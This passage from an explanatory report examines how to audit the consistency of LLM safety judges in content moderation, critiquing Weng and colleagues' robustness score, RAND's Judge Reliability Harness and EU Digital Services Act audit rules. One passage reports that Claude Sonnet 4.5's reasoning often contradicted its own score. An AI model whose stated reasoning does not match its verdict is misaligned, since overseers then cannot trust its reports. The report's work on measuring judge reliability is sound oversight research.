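- S is a scaling constant, set at 5.

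GPT-5.4-mini has the highest score of the five judges, 0.70.

| Part | Value | Weighted deduction |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.011 | 0.4 × 0.011 = 0.0044 |
| 1 − D | 1 − 122/123 = 0.008 | 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.0024 |
| U | 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.0540 |
| Total | | 0.0608 |

Multiplying the total by 5 gives 0.304, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.696, which rounds to 0.70. Weng and colleagues call a judge "robust" if it scores at least 0.8, "moderate" from 0.6 up to 0.8, "fragile" from 0.4 up to 0.6, and "unreliable" below 0.4.

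Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of how much each failure matters. When they drew 2,000 random sets of weights, GPT-5.4-mini came first among the four smaller judges in nearly all of them. The scale affects the labels and the apparent gaps between judges, but not the ranking. They chose 5 so that the worst result, Gemini's when unreadable verdicts count as flips, would be near zero, at 0.03. They report that judges differ "by more than a factor of 20". With a scale of 4, the same two judges would score 0.76 and 0.22, a factor of about three and a half.

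The bigger problem is U, which accounts for nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.4-mini's deduction. U is the proportion of flips that are unreasonable, regardless of how many flips there are. Suppose a judge flips once in 10,000 verdicts, on a clear case under a certified rewrite. Its U is 100%, so its score is zero. A judge with 1,000 flips, 200 of them unreasonable, would lose only 0.3 for U.

GPT-5.6-sol shows the effect in practice. It had no excess flips and a perfect D, but 31% of its flips were unreasonable, so it scores 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.54, and counts as fragile. A judge whose flips all came from jitter could score even lower. Three of the five rewrite types were certified, and for most judges two-thirds of the records used to calculate U were clear cases, so 40% of purely random flips would count as "unreasonable". Such a judge would score 0.40 whether its jitter was 0.1% or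 10%. Only half of GPT-5.4-mini's records were clear, which lowers the expected share to 30% and gives it an unearned advantage.

D has a similar flaw because it doesn't measure how many verdicts change. A judge that almost never used the policy would get a perfect score on D if it changed only one verdict, in the right direction.

Scores also vary with the date and the policy. The table shows the original results, a later repeat with the same number of runs, and the test with a second policy. Gemini's ranges depend on how unreadable verdicts are counted.

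| Safety judge | Original | Later repeat | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

DeepSeek went from "unreliable" to the top score. Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku even though its excess flip rate was much larger.

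### The Judge Card

The score is one line on the Judge Card, a longer form that is more useful than the score alone. The card lists the judge, its version, the audit date, the policy, the test records, the temperature, the output format, and the rules for parsing and retrying. It then reports the jitter, the flip rate for each kind of rewrite with its confidence interval, the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and the unreadable outputs. A reader who disagrees with the score's weights can ignore it and compare these parts directly.

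A marketplace would need to add fields to the card for paraphrased content, edits to the facts in the reasoning, the reasoning effort, and the random seed. It would also be better to replace U with the excess flip rate on clear cases, which Weng and colleagues already calculate.

### Other protocols from 2026

Most other protocols vary the content being judged and keep the policy fixed. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present free software from the research organisation RAND that generates tests for any judge. The software rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses, changes its spacing or length, paraphrases it, or resubmits it unchanged. They used it to test four general models as judges on three benchmarks of harmful or risky behaviour and one of student essays.

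The harness reports how often the judge's verdict matches the expected label. This mixes consistency with accuracy, because a judge that repeats the same mistake every time still scores lower. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and responses, the judges averaged 72% on paraphrases and 68% on plain repeats. Paraphrasing is unlikely to have made them more consistent, so these figures don't isolate its effect. The test also used only ten items for most benchmarks and 16 for AgentHarm, which tests agents. For a score of seven out of ten, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does, but supporting that would take a much larger test, and their own results on one of the four benchmarks show the opposite.

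Dev and colleagues had a model edit AgentHarm transcripts to introduce violations, and human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16. Without that review, an audit would have counted errors in the test as errors by the judge. Dev and colleagues also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often contradicted its score, so they used Claude Opus 4.5 for this benchmark instead. Switching models is reasonable in a software demonstration, but an auditor should report such a contradiction as a finding.

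*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends gathering separate evidence that a judge's output is valid, that it handles clones (duplicate items) properly, and that it is useful for the intended task. In its study of 102 items, the results passed every test on clones but failed both strict tests of usefulness. An auditor who stopped after the first step of the procedure above could likewise discover too late that a classifier that passed that step is not useful for its task.

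### What EU law asks of audits

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The rules for these audits, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), give an auditor enough power to carry out all five steps. The platform must provide access to its data, staff, computer systems and testing environments, explain its algorithms, and hand over the past and present measurements it uses to monitor its own compliance.

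However, the rules don't require a consistency test. Auditors must always analyse whether the platform meets each obligation, including where algorithms are involved, but they only have to test those algorithms if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. An auditor could argue that unstable verdicts raise such doubts about whether the platform meets its duty to handle complaints in a non-arbitrary way. The regulation doesn't mention repeated runs or reworded policies.

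Its rules on sampling would suit a consistency audit well. The auditor must choose the sample without interference from the platform, make it representative, take account of changes to the service during the year, and justify its size. An auditor who tested 200 posts would have to defend a margin of error of three points. The regulation also counts an error in the testing environment as a misstatement by the platform. That could matter if the test server ran with batch-invariant kernels and the live service did not, since the auditor would miss the jitter that users experience.

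The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and to describe the purposes of their automated tools and any safeguards. Very large platforms must break the indicators down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides the reporting template, which has been compulsory since July 2025. Very large platforms report every six months and other platforms every year, while most micro and small enterprises are exempt.

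An error rate has the same weakness as any accuracy score, but a platform could also choose to publish its jitter and excess flip rate. Auditors must check that published figures are free of material errors and omissions that would make them misleading, but an accurate error rate from a single run could pass that check. Platforms must keep the reports for at least five years, but this duty doesn't cover the prompts and raw outputs that a later auditor would need to recalculate the figures.

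It is unclear whether any published audit has measured how often verdicts flip. Readers can check individual reports, because auditors must describe their methods and attach the results of any tests of algorithms. However, platforms may remove confidential material before publication. If the section on automated moderation gives only an error rate, with no repeated runs, the auditors haven't tested consistency.
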